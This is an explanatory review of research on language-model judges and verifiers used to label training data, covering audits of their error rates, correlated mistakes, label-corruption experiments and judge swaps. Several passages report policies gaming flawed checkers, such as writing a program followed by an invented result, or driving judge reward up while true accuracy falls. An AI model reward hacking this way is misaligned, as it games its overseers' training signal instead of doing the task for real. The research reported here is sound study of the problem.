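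Most language-model judges seem to err towards accepting answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge that checked answers against rubrics (lists of criteria) and was compared with a panel of stronger models, whose labels were treated as correct. Its false positive rate was 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science, while its false negative rates were 6.8% and 4.4%. They also cite a study in which most of the answers that a group of checkers disagreed on turned out to be incorrect. They conclude that the direction of error depends less on the type of checker than on what it tests and who built it. A developer therefore has to measure both rates for each judge, since its accuracy and type aren't enough to determine which error is more common.

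Li and colleagues also found that a larger judge is not always more accurate. When given the full answer and a reference answer and allowed to reason at length, Qwen3-14B was right 91.1% of the time. Qwen3-32B was right 84.7% of the time, about the same as Qwen3-8B. Results also varied by subject. Qwen3-14B accepted 98.5% of correct answers in physics but only 80.1% in mathematics, even though it had the reference answer in both subjects.

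### Questions the judge cannot answer

All the judges that Li and colleagues tested had a reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues examined what happens when a judge has no reference answer and does not know the answer itself. They had already asked each judge model to answer the questions, and human graders had marked its answers, so they knew which questions each judge could answer correctly.

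The table gives Cohen's kappa for agreement between the judges and the human graders in their verdicts on single answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, expert reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
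| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Judges without a reference answer did little better than chance on questions they could not answer themselves. Even GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, failed about a third of the finance questions.

Part of the drop may come from how kappa is calculated, since it tends to be lower when nearly all the answers are wrong, as they may be on hard questions. With the same error rates, the example judge from MATH-500 would have a kappa of 0.50 on a set where half the answers are correct, but only 0.22 where a tenth are. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o's agreement on the same set of questions it could not answer rose from 0.16 to 0.81 when it was given a correct reference answer from an expert.

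The same pattern appeared when the judges chose between two answers. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on questions it could not. With an expert reference, kappa rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Every pair in this test contained one correct and one incorrect answer, which makes the task easier than labelling real preference data, where both answers may be wrong.

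A developer without experts might have the judge write its own reference answer before comparing responses. Doing this raised GPT-4o's agreement on pairs from 0.78 to 0.86 for questions it answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 for questions it got wrong.

The correctness of the reference mattered more than who had written it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with human experts' answers. When the team deliberately put mistakes into the expert references, kappa fell to 0.21 because the judges rejected many correct answers. Having an expert check a model's answer, which takes less work than writing one, may therefore give most of the benefit of an expert-written reference. With an expert reference, even the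 small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the graders more than GPT-4o did without one.

JudgeBench (2025), an earlier benchmark that Tan and colleagues built from existing datasets, also tested whether judges could pick the correct answer out of two. Krumdick and colleagues describe the judges' performance on it as poor. Those judges date from 2024, and newer models can solve many more such problems, so the scores are little use for estimating the accuracy of a judge that a developer would choose today. JudgeBench also found that models judge better on problems they can solve, which matches the results on the finance questions.

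### Hard problems and strong policies

The finance study covered 200 questions and five judges. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger audit, using answer keys instead of human graders. They tested 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model answered every problem 64 times so that the team could measure how hard the problem was. Each model then judged eight answers per problem from each of the 15 models, half of them correct where possible, without seeing a reference answer.

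Harder problems mainly led to more false negatives. Gupta and Joshi's figures from this study show that the judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason in the judges' written reasoning. A judge often solves the problem itself and compares the results, so when its own solution is wrong, it rejects a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

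False positive rates depended more on which model had written the answer than on difficulty, which had no consistent effect. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from a different set of problems.

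Zhou and colleagues explain the rise by the kind of mistakes the models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make other visible errors. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, producing a wrong solution that reads like a right one. Visible errors did become less frequent as the models got stronger.

These errors could have a large effect on training data. Suppose a policy answers half the questions correctly and the judge accepts every correct answer. With a false positive rate of 32%, 76% of the accepted answers are correct. With a rate of 83%, only 55% are correct, barely more than the 50% expected from picking answers at random.

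A policy also becomes stronger during training, so the same judge may become worse at labelling its answers. The audit cannot show this, because it compared different models rather than one model at different stages. Gupta and Joshi see the same limitation in nearly all published error rates, which come from fixed sets of answers. They suspect that such audits understate how many exploitable errors a policy will find, but note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

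Choosing a more capable judge helped in some cases. Zhou and colleagues measured judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of incorrect answers rejected. It equals $(1+J)/2$, so a judge whose verdicts carry no information scores 0.5. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, which the 15 models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, it levelled off at about 0.65 (a J of 0.3) even for the best judges.

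On hard reasoning problems, the judges' balanced accuracy was below 0.5, so J was negative. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a judge with a negative J pushes the policy towards wrong answers. A developer could easily miss this, because the same judges had a positive J on average.

The judge's average accuracy is especially misleading here because the policy learns little from questions it nearly always solves, which are the ones the judge labels most accurately. The policy learns more from harder questions that it sometimes solves, and the judge is less reliable on those. Gupta and Joshi cite two other benchmarks with similar drops. In one, general-purpose models lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8. In the other, 18 judges checked disputed rubric criteria, and their balanced accuracy on the harder half ranged from 56% to 85%.

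Zhou and colleagues also measured how much answers improve when a system keeps only those a judge accepts. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B led the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Filtering helped the weaker model more because that model's mistakes were easier to catch. When strong models wrote the answers, filtering added at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o was little better as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B.

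These judges are from 2024 and 2025. Many of the hard problems would be easy for a current model, but current policies are stronger too. The results suggest that a judge's error rates depend on its ability relative to the difficulty of the question and the strength of the policy, so a new judge would need a new audit on answers from the policy whose outputs it will label.

### Mistakes that judges share

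If judges made different mistakes, a developer could remove many of those mistakes by taking a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. This is simpler than grading a long answer, but 100 people had labelled each item, which is an unusually large number, and Kohli treated the majority view as the truth.

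Each of the nine judges mislabelled between 28% and 36% of 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one. The judges agreed on a label for 319 items, and 9.1% of these unanimous labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

Kohli expressed the overlap as an effective number of votes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $r$, this number is

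$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are independent ($r = 0$), and as one vote if they always err together ($r = 1$). The measured correlation $r$ was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above $1/r$, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the vote reached about 94%. On two other datasets with the same kind of human labels, the best judge was more accurate than the vote, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a developer would need trusted labels to identify the best judge.

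Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.389 between models from different developers and about 0.44 between models from the same developer. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Ambiguity in the items does not seem to fully explain why the judges were worth so few independent votes. Kohli drew a third of the items from those that had divided the human annotators most. On such items the majority label may be only the more popular reading, and judges that favour the other reading would seem to share a mistake. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. The result also held on RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers and the better answer is fixed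 in advance. That task is closer to labelling preference pairs, and the judges did much better on it, with a majority vote that was right 92.7% of the time. They were still worth only 2.0 votes, and the best single judge was more accurate than the majority vote, at 95.5%.

The nine models' shared mistakes suggest that judges do not err at random, since random errors would not fall on the same items. Some of the overlap may reflect the difficulty of the items. Kohli estimated that difficulty explains only 7% to 14% of the gap between the real vote and the simulated one on the main dataset. However, Kohli measured difficulty by human disagreement, and the items that are hard for models may not be the ones that divide people. The shared mistakes also followed a pattern. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the items were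 true contradictions.

A developer can learn only a limited amount about one judge by comparing its labels with a second judge's. When the two agree, they may both be right or may both have made the same mistake, and the developer can find out which only with a label from another source.

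## Controlled experiments: corrupting labels on purpose

Audits measure how often a judge is wrong, but not how much its mistakes harm the policy. To measure that harm, researchers corrupt a known share of labels they trust, then compare a policy trained on the corrupted set with one trained on the clean labels. Rad and colleagues did this with unit-test results and found that random errors mostly slow learning as long as J stays above zero. Other teams have corrupted preference pairs, rewards and answer keys, sometimes non-randomly.

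### Reversed preference pairs

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, reversed the preference labels on some of the pairs used in DPO training. They trained Google's T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters and is tiny by current standards, to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful replies in a dialogue. A reward model with 11 billion parameters served as the gold judge. It provided the true preference for each pair and was used after training to measure the win rate, which is how often the policy's answers beat those from before DPO.

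The team corrupted the preferences in three ways. The first reversed pairs at random. The second made a reversal more likely when the gold judge gave the two answers similar scores, as might happen with a hesitant human annotator. The third added random noise to each score before comparing them, to imitate an imprecise reward model.

When fewer than 30% of pairs were mislabelled, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting point more than half the time at 45% noise, but not at 50%.

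The theory of random flips may explain why the losses accelerate as the flip rate rises. Offsetting the noise takes about six times as many pairs as clean labels would need at a flip rate of 30%, but 100 times as many at 45%. Gao and colleagues kept the dataset the same size throughout, so no extra pairs offset the noise. The noise rates they collected from earlier work on AI judges ran from 15% to just over 41%, so some judges may operate where a small loss of accuracy greatly increases the number of pairs needed.

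All three kinds of noise did about the same harm when applied at the same rate, and the team concluded that the rate matters more than the type. However, none of the three depended on anything in an answer except its quality, so the experiment did not test the effect of a judge that favours long or confident answers, which gives the policy a false pattern to learn.

Gao and colleagues also tried discarding pairs with similar gold scores. At a confidence threshold of 80%, the filter removed more than half of the data, yet it improved the policy whenever the errors fell mainly on close pairs. It did not help against completely random reversals, which are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. A developer could not copy this filter exactly, because it relied on the gold judge's scores. Stronger regularization, through a larger $\beta$ or dropout (randomly switching off parts of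 the network during training), did not help and sometimes made results worse.

### Flipped rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO. They flipped the rewards for some questions, so that every correct answer to those questions earned 0 and every incorrect answer earned 1.

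With clean rewards, the policy's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9%. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, it still peaked at 72.0%. Training failed at 50%, where the rewards carry no information. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40%, although it learned more slowly, but Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to zero at 30%. Lv and colleagues attribute this drop to Llama's weaker reasoning ability before training.

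Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on programming. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, sampling 16 answers to each, and rewarded each answer for the share of three unit tests it passed. They inverted every test result for all 16 answers to a problem at once, with a chosen probability. The table gives the average reward late in training on 90 other problems, scored with the true test results. The model scored 0.487 before training.

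| Groups flipped | Reward late in training | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (results varied widely between runs) |

The intervals are wide enough to allow a loss of nearly three points at 20% noise, so the results do not establish a safe level. As in the DPO experiment, most of the damage came after 30%.

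Flipping individual answers did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a 10% flip rate, Qwen3 8B finished at 0.883 with group flips and 0.863 with single-answer flips. GLM4 9B, from another developer, finished at 0.895 with group flips and 0.835 with single-answer flips.

The arithmetic of GRPO explains at least part of this gap. Inverting a whole group exactly reverses every advantage in it, so the policy takes a step in the wrong direction. The average step is still $1-2p$ times the clean one, where $p$ is here the flip rate, so a 10% flip rate leaves it at 80% of the clean step.

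Flipping individual rewards interferes with the comparison between answers in a group. Suppose only one of 16 answers is correct and rewards are either 0 or 1. If each reward has a 10% chance of being flipped, 1.5 of the 15 wrong answers are rewarded on average, and the correct answer's average advantage drops to about 59% of its value without flips.

Lv and colleagues did not flip single answers because they expected that doing so would slow learning but barely change the final result. The programming results are evidence against that expectation, at least for runs of about 260 steps, but Plesner and colleagues ran most of the single-answer conditions only once or twice.

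The noise was easier to tolerate for two reasons. The researchers redrew the label flips each time a problem came up, so later passes could undo the effect of an earlier mistake. They also left one part of the reward intact, a penalty for answers without a code block, so the policy could learn to include one even at 50% noise.

### Gains without correct labels

The last point complicates all such experiments, because a policy may improve during training for reasons unrelated to the labels. Lv and colleagues tested this by rewarding their policy for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", without checking any answers. Its MATH-500 score peaked at 70.2%, before its answers grew long enough to hit the length limit.

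How robust the policy looks depends on the baseline. Measured from the starting score of 5%, the policy kept about 95% of its clean-label gain after the labels on 40% of questions were flipped. But checking answers raised the peak score by only 5.6 points over rewarding phrases, and the flips removed 3.8 of those points. By that measure, the noise removed about two thirds of what the correct labels had contributed.

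A more extreme experiment, by Shao and colleagues, started a dispute. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points when it was trained with entirely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The Qwen model's gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release.

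Shao and colleagues' explanation is clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the policy. They argue that clipping amplifies habits the model already has, in this case a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, which is known as contamination. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on newly generated calculation problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. Another study found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the effect of clipping was too small to explain the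 gains. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

Whichever explanation is right, a rising score does not prove that a policy learned from its labels. If a policy can raise its benchmark score through recall or tidy formatting, label noise will look less harmful than it is. A fair test needs a policy trained on rewards with no information about correctness, problems newer than the model, and models from more than one family. Few experiments fully meet the last condition. Of the 46 studies Gupta and Joshi counted that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

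### Wrong answer keys

Shao and colleagues had also trained a policy on answer keys they believed were all wrong, and it still came within 5% of one trained on correct keys. The supposedly wrong keys came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own attempts at the problems. Zhu and Kang (2026) examined them in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, then used a symbolic checker and another GPT-5 model to check whether the keys matched any of them. They found 16.4% of the keys were right, often because a problem had several valid answers and the original dataset listed only one.

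They removed these keys, which left 12,769 problems, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. With every key wrong, the policy finished 9.0 points below the clean run on MATH-500, 10.0 points below on AIME problems and 8.5 points below on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than the untrained model.

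Performance fell at every level of corruption the team tested, but it fell less when fewer keys were wrong. The average drop was 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

When a question's answer key is a mistake taken from the policy's own outputs, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts one wrong answer that the policy already tends to give. J is therefore negative for that question, even if it is positive over the whole dataset. The policy also finds the reward easily. It collected 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from the correct ones, and its outputs lost variety faster.

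Zhu and Kang also tried random keys, such as an arbitrary whole number. Training on these keys left the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, possibly because almost no answers match such a key and GRPO gives extra weight to the rare accidental matches.

Real datasets also contain persistent errors. To test the effect of human mistakes, Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version, original and corrected. Models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples. The larger models lost accuracy too, so the problem is not limited to small models.

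### "Good enough" and "destructive"

The titles of two 2026 papers, one by Plesner and colleagues and the other by Zhu and Kang, seem to contradict each other. According to Gupta and Joshi, both can be right because Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that followed the policy's own errors.

The measurements are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. With 10% of the labels corrupted, Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of 0.6 points, and Zhu and Kang measured 1.5, which is within Plesner and colleagues' margin of error. One team compared its result with the large gain over an untrained model, and the other with a policy trained only to format its answers.

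A 50% corruption rate also has different effects in the two experiments. Flipping half of the groups leaves a J of zero, and the policy learns nothing about correctness. When half of the answer keys are wrong, the other half still provide perfect labels, so the policy can keep learning. Noise percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the authors specify what they corrupted.

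In practice, random flips and wrong keys differ mainly in whether more training would help. Extra data or steps should average out random flips, but a wrong key pushes the policy in the same direction on every pass. Zhu and Kang stopped after three passes because they saw no further improvement. They also tried five modified training algorithms on data with 50% wrong keys, but their policy still performed well below the one trained on clean data.

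Random noise can also do substantial damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which independent label flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes, which can both turn slower learning into a lower final score. It also left out clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about six points.

### Errors tied to a feature of the answer

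Zhu and Kang's wrong keys differed from question to question, so the policy could not earn the false rewards with one general trick. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that one trick can exploit. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with unlimited new problems and a perfect checker. Both models solved about 20% of the problems before training and about 90% after training with the uncorrupted checker. The team then made the checker err whenever an answer had a chosen feature.

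| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the true value | Plateau below the clean result |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with a certain programming-related word | Collapse to nearly zero |

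False negatives did surprisingly little lasting damage. When the checker rejected all English answers, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A policy can often find another way to present a correct answer that the checker accepts, but this is impossible if the checker rejects everything in a subject area, because training on that area then gives no signal.

False positives were worse because the policy learned to produce them. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, and learning stalled.

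Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% for the opening word and 0.6% for the programming word, compared with 85.6% after clean training. The policy could put the opening word in front of an ordinary, mostly correct calculation. With the programming word, it instead wrote out a program and then an invented result.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a feature $t$:

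$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of sampled answers that have the feature, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage answer $i$ would receive from a perfect checker. $C(t)$ is positive if answers with the feature are better than average and negative if they are worse.

The team repeated the experiment using many short word sequences as features. Sequences that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative, and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare sequences with a negative advantage tended to disappear during training before they could do harm. Rare sequences with a positive advantage could spread along with correct answers and still cause a plateau. Each sequence had only one training run, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

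No one could have predicted the collapse from J. The checker with the programming word accepted every correct answer, so its false negative rate was zero and its J could not fall below zero. Accuracy collapsed because answers with the programming word were rewarded every time, while ordinary answers were at first rewarded about one time in five. As the policy used the word more often, it gave fewer correct answers.

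The initial error rate did not predict the final results any better. In one variant, the checker accepted approximate answers only if they fell on one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B, probably because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### From injected errors to real judges

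Egashira and colleagues needed to know the correct labels and the feature that triggered the error to calculate a conditional advantage. A developer using a real judge usually knows neither, and the judge may respond to several features at once.

Random flips are also more regular than the errors that audits found in real judges. The flips affect easy and hard questions equally, usually make false positives and false negatives equally common, and occur at the same rate throughout training. Tolerance of 30% or 40% random noise is therefore weak evidence that a judge with 70% or 60% accuracy would be good enough.

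But natural errors are not always worse than artificial ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The policy had not learned to produce more of the programs that the tests wrongly accepted.

Lv and colleagues made the errors more realistic by training reward models to different levels of accuracy on open-ended questions. A policy trained with an 85% accurate model beat one trained with a 75% accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, and one trained with a 65% accurate model by about 25%. The least accurate model's scores were also bunched closer together, which itself weakens the training signal, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of lower accuracy.

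Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with judge models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704, well below the 0.817 that policies reached with 40% of their groups flipped. They did one training run with each judge, and the judges differed in both the number and kinds of mistakes they made.

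In the run with the small judge, the policy's true score peaked early and fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With constant error rates and a positive J, the average reward can rise only if accuracy rises too, so the judge's error rates may have shifted as the policy's answers changed. But the judge scored the 374 training problems and the unit tests scored the validation problems, so the policy may also have overfitted to the training problems.

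## Judge swaps: training the same policy with weaker and stronger judges

Plesner and colleagues tested the effect of judge ability directly by training the same policy with a smaller and a larger code-reading judge. If judge ability limits how much a policy can gain from training, a more accurate judge should produce a better policy. Their result fits this prediction, but other judge swaps seem to contradict it. In one of them, a labeller with 125 million parameters did as well as human annotators.

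### Five checkers for one policy

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared five checkers with very different scores on *VerifyBench*, their benchmark for judges, which is separate from the benchmark of the same name by Li and colleagues. It contains 2,000 answers from 22 models, each with a reference answer. Half of the answers are correct. The team used each checker to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems. The policy gave 16 answers to each problem, and the team tested it every ten steps on three other sets of problems: MATH-500, AMC 2023 and MinervaMath.

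| Checker | Accuracy on the benchmark | J |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 |
| Math-Verify, a rule-based program | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 |

Half of the answers are correct, so J is twice the accuracy minus 1.

The policy made significant gains with Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b as judges. Yan and colleagues write that less accurate judges "may even degrade the model's capability". Gupta and Joshi describe the same results more definitely, saying that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less pushed the policy below its starting point and judges with 92% or more improved it. None of the five judges scored between 81% and 92%, so the experiment cannot show where the harm begins or whether there is a sharp threshold.

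A decline under Qwen3-1.7B would be surprising, because the model of Rad and colleagues predicts improvement at a J of 0.62. J may have been lower during training than on the benchmark, where the answers came from other models and only 55% were about mathematics. Or the judge may have made systematic errors that the policy learned to exploit. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address this problem, known as reward hacking.

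In a second experiment, all the answers were written before training began, so the policy could not adapt to the judge. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each training question from GSM8K and MATH, a judge picked out the ones it considered correct, and the policy, Llama-3.1-8B, learned to imitate them. The policy did better on all three tests when the judge was gpt-oss-20b than when it was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy on the benchmark was 73%. A less accurate judge therefore produces a worse policy even when the policy cannot exploit its errors.

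Yan and colleagues do not discuss how the policy trained with Math-Verify performed. If accuracy alone decided the outcome, Math-Verify should have harmed the policy, because it is right only 67% of the time. Other experiments suggest that rule-based checkers are better training judges than this figure implies.

### When a better checker adds little

xVerify is a family of models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned to compare a final answer with a reference. It is far more accurate than Math-Verify. But according to Gupta and Joshi, using it to supply rewards improved the policy by only 0.8 points over Math-Verify.

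Part of the reason may be that the accuracy figures include types of answer that are rare in mathematics training. On Yan and colleagues' benchmark, a three-billion-parameter version of xVerify was right 90% of the time, 23 percentage points more than Math-Verify. On numerical answers, the gap was only four points, 90% against 86%. Math-Verify fell behind mainly on multiple-choice and text answers, where it did little better than chance. If most of the training questions had numerical answers, there were few errors for xVerify to correct.

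The direction of the errors probably matters too, since a policy can learn to avoid a rule-based checker's false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to put their final answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. The checker's false negative rate then falls during training although the checker has not changed, and a benchmark of answers from other models cannot capture that fall.

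*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests whether the choice of checker matters more for some kinds of answer than others. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DeepScaleR, whose answers are easier to check, and on the Principia Collection, whose answers are harder. On each dataset they used three checkers: Math-Verify, a small model called general-verifier, and gpt-oss-120b, a large general-purpose model. They concluded that a strong model-based checker becomes highly important when answers are harder to verify. They had also tested gpt-oss-120b on 168 answers about which Math-Verify and another strong judge disagreed, and it agreed with the labels 95% of the time. These cases were chosen to be difficult for Math-Verify, so they show where a model can help but overstate how often it does.

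Judges of similar size can also have opposite effects. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares two small models as the judge in a hybrid checker, which combines rules with a model. With a three-billion-parameter xVerify model, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward from a stronger checker that included GPT-4o, and the policy's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose to 21.7%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning, the two rewards diverged after 450 steps and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Even the policy trained with the xVerify judge was only level with, or somewhat better than, those trained with the other checkers in the study. In this experiment, avoiding a judge that the policy could exploit mattered far more than choosing the best of the others.

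### Swapping the writer and the judge

All these checkers had a reference answer. For open-ended requests, the judge must rely on its own standards, and the choice of judge can have a very large effect. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a nine-billion-parameter Google model, on data that models had produced without human labels. Gemma played a range of characters and wrote a request for each one. A model then wrote two answers to each request, and a judge picked the better one. The team varied the answering model and the judge separately, using either Gemma or Llama-3-8B-Instruct in each role.

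The test for the policies was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a grader model, here Qwen2-72B-Instruct, compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate in the table corrects for graders' tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Writer of the answers | Judge | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemma | Llama | 34.4% | 58.4% |
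| Llama | Llama | 34.4% | 59.3% |
| Llama | Gemma | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 74.1% | 70.3% |

Changing the judge moved the win rate by almost 40 points, compared with about one point at most for changing the writer. Yin and colleagues conclude that judging quality is the critical factor.

However, much of this difference seems to come from length, since correcting for length shrinks the effect of changing the judge to between 8 and 12 points. The correction raises the untrained policy's win rate, so its answers were probably shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. It lowers the win rate of the policy trained with Gemma as judge, so training probably made that policy's answers longer. Gemma's labels may therefore have favoured long answers more than Llama's did.

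The results also do not show that the more capable model is the better judge. Yin and colleagues inferred judging ability from the trained policies and never measured the judges' accuracy. Labels from GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, gave a length-controlled win rate of 63.4%, compared with 70.3% from Gemma's own labels and 71.5% from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The answers that the three judges chose had similar average quality scores, from 9.52 to 9.58 out of 10, so small differences in the judges' preferences seem to have had large effects on the policies.

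These differences would probably have been smaller with DPO than with SimPO, the training algorithm the team used. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no frozen copy of the starting policy to limit how far training can move it. Training on random labels cut the policy's win rate from 39.3% to 8.8%, although such labels should push it in no particular direction on average. With Gemma's labels, SimPO raised the win rate to 74.0%, while DPO raised it to only 49.8%.

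The gains were also mostly in how the policy answered requests, and much less in what it knew. With a larger dataset of 60,000 pairs that Gemma wrote and judged, the policy's average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 74.28 to 74.41, while its score on GSM8K fell by two points. Replacing Gemma's requests with ones from UltraFeedback, a public collection, lowered the win rate from 72.3% to 55.8%. Yin and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback contains mathematics and reasoning questions that Gemma struggles to handle. This would fit the audits, where judges without a reference did little better than chance on questions they could not answer.

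### A judge with 125 million parameters

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) reports the strongest evidence against the idea that the judge's size limits how well a policy can be trained. The smallest labeller, OPT-125M, was about a hundredth the size of the largest policy it helped to train. Tao and Li used Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. They first trained the labeller with DPO on part of the human labels, then had it label the remaining pairs. For each answer, the labeller computed $g(y)$ from the DPO formula, which measures how much more likely DPO had made that answer. It marked the answer with the higher value as chosen.

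A gold reward model scored policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters about the same or higher when they were trained on these labels instead of human ones. GPT-4 compared the two versions of each of five policies and chose each version about half the time. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, so its result could be off by about ten percentage points.

Tao and Li also swapped the labeller. For a policy with 1.3 billion parameters, labellers with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave nearly the same result. GPT-4, used with only a prompt, sometimes did worse than the smallest labeller.

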